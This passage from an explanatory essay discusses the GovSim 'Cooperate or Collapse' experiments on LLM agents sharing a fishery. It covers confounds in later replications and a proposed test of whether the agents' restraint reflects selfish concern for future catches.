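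*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) revisits the claim and describes the principle as the question "What if everybody does this?" But the sentence it gave the agents also included the sustainable amount, so its comparison can't separate the two explanations either. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran GovSim with newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B, but varied the relations between the agents, not the universalization sentence. The models in the original experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may need less help with the arithmetic, so the original percentages are mainly of historical interest.

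Even a clean result would not show what ends the agents are pursuing. Piatti and colleagues point out that a purely selfish agent must also limit its catch if it wants fish in later months. An agent that takes less after reading the sentence may be protecting its own future catch, much as Kant's merchant protects his business. To test this, an experimenter could tell one agent that it will leave the lake for good after this month while the others stay. If that agent then takes as much as it can, the sentence had only led it to protect its own future catch.
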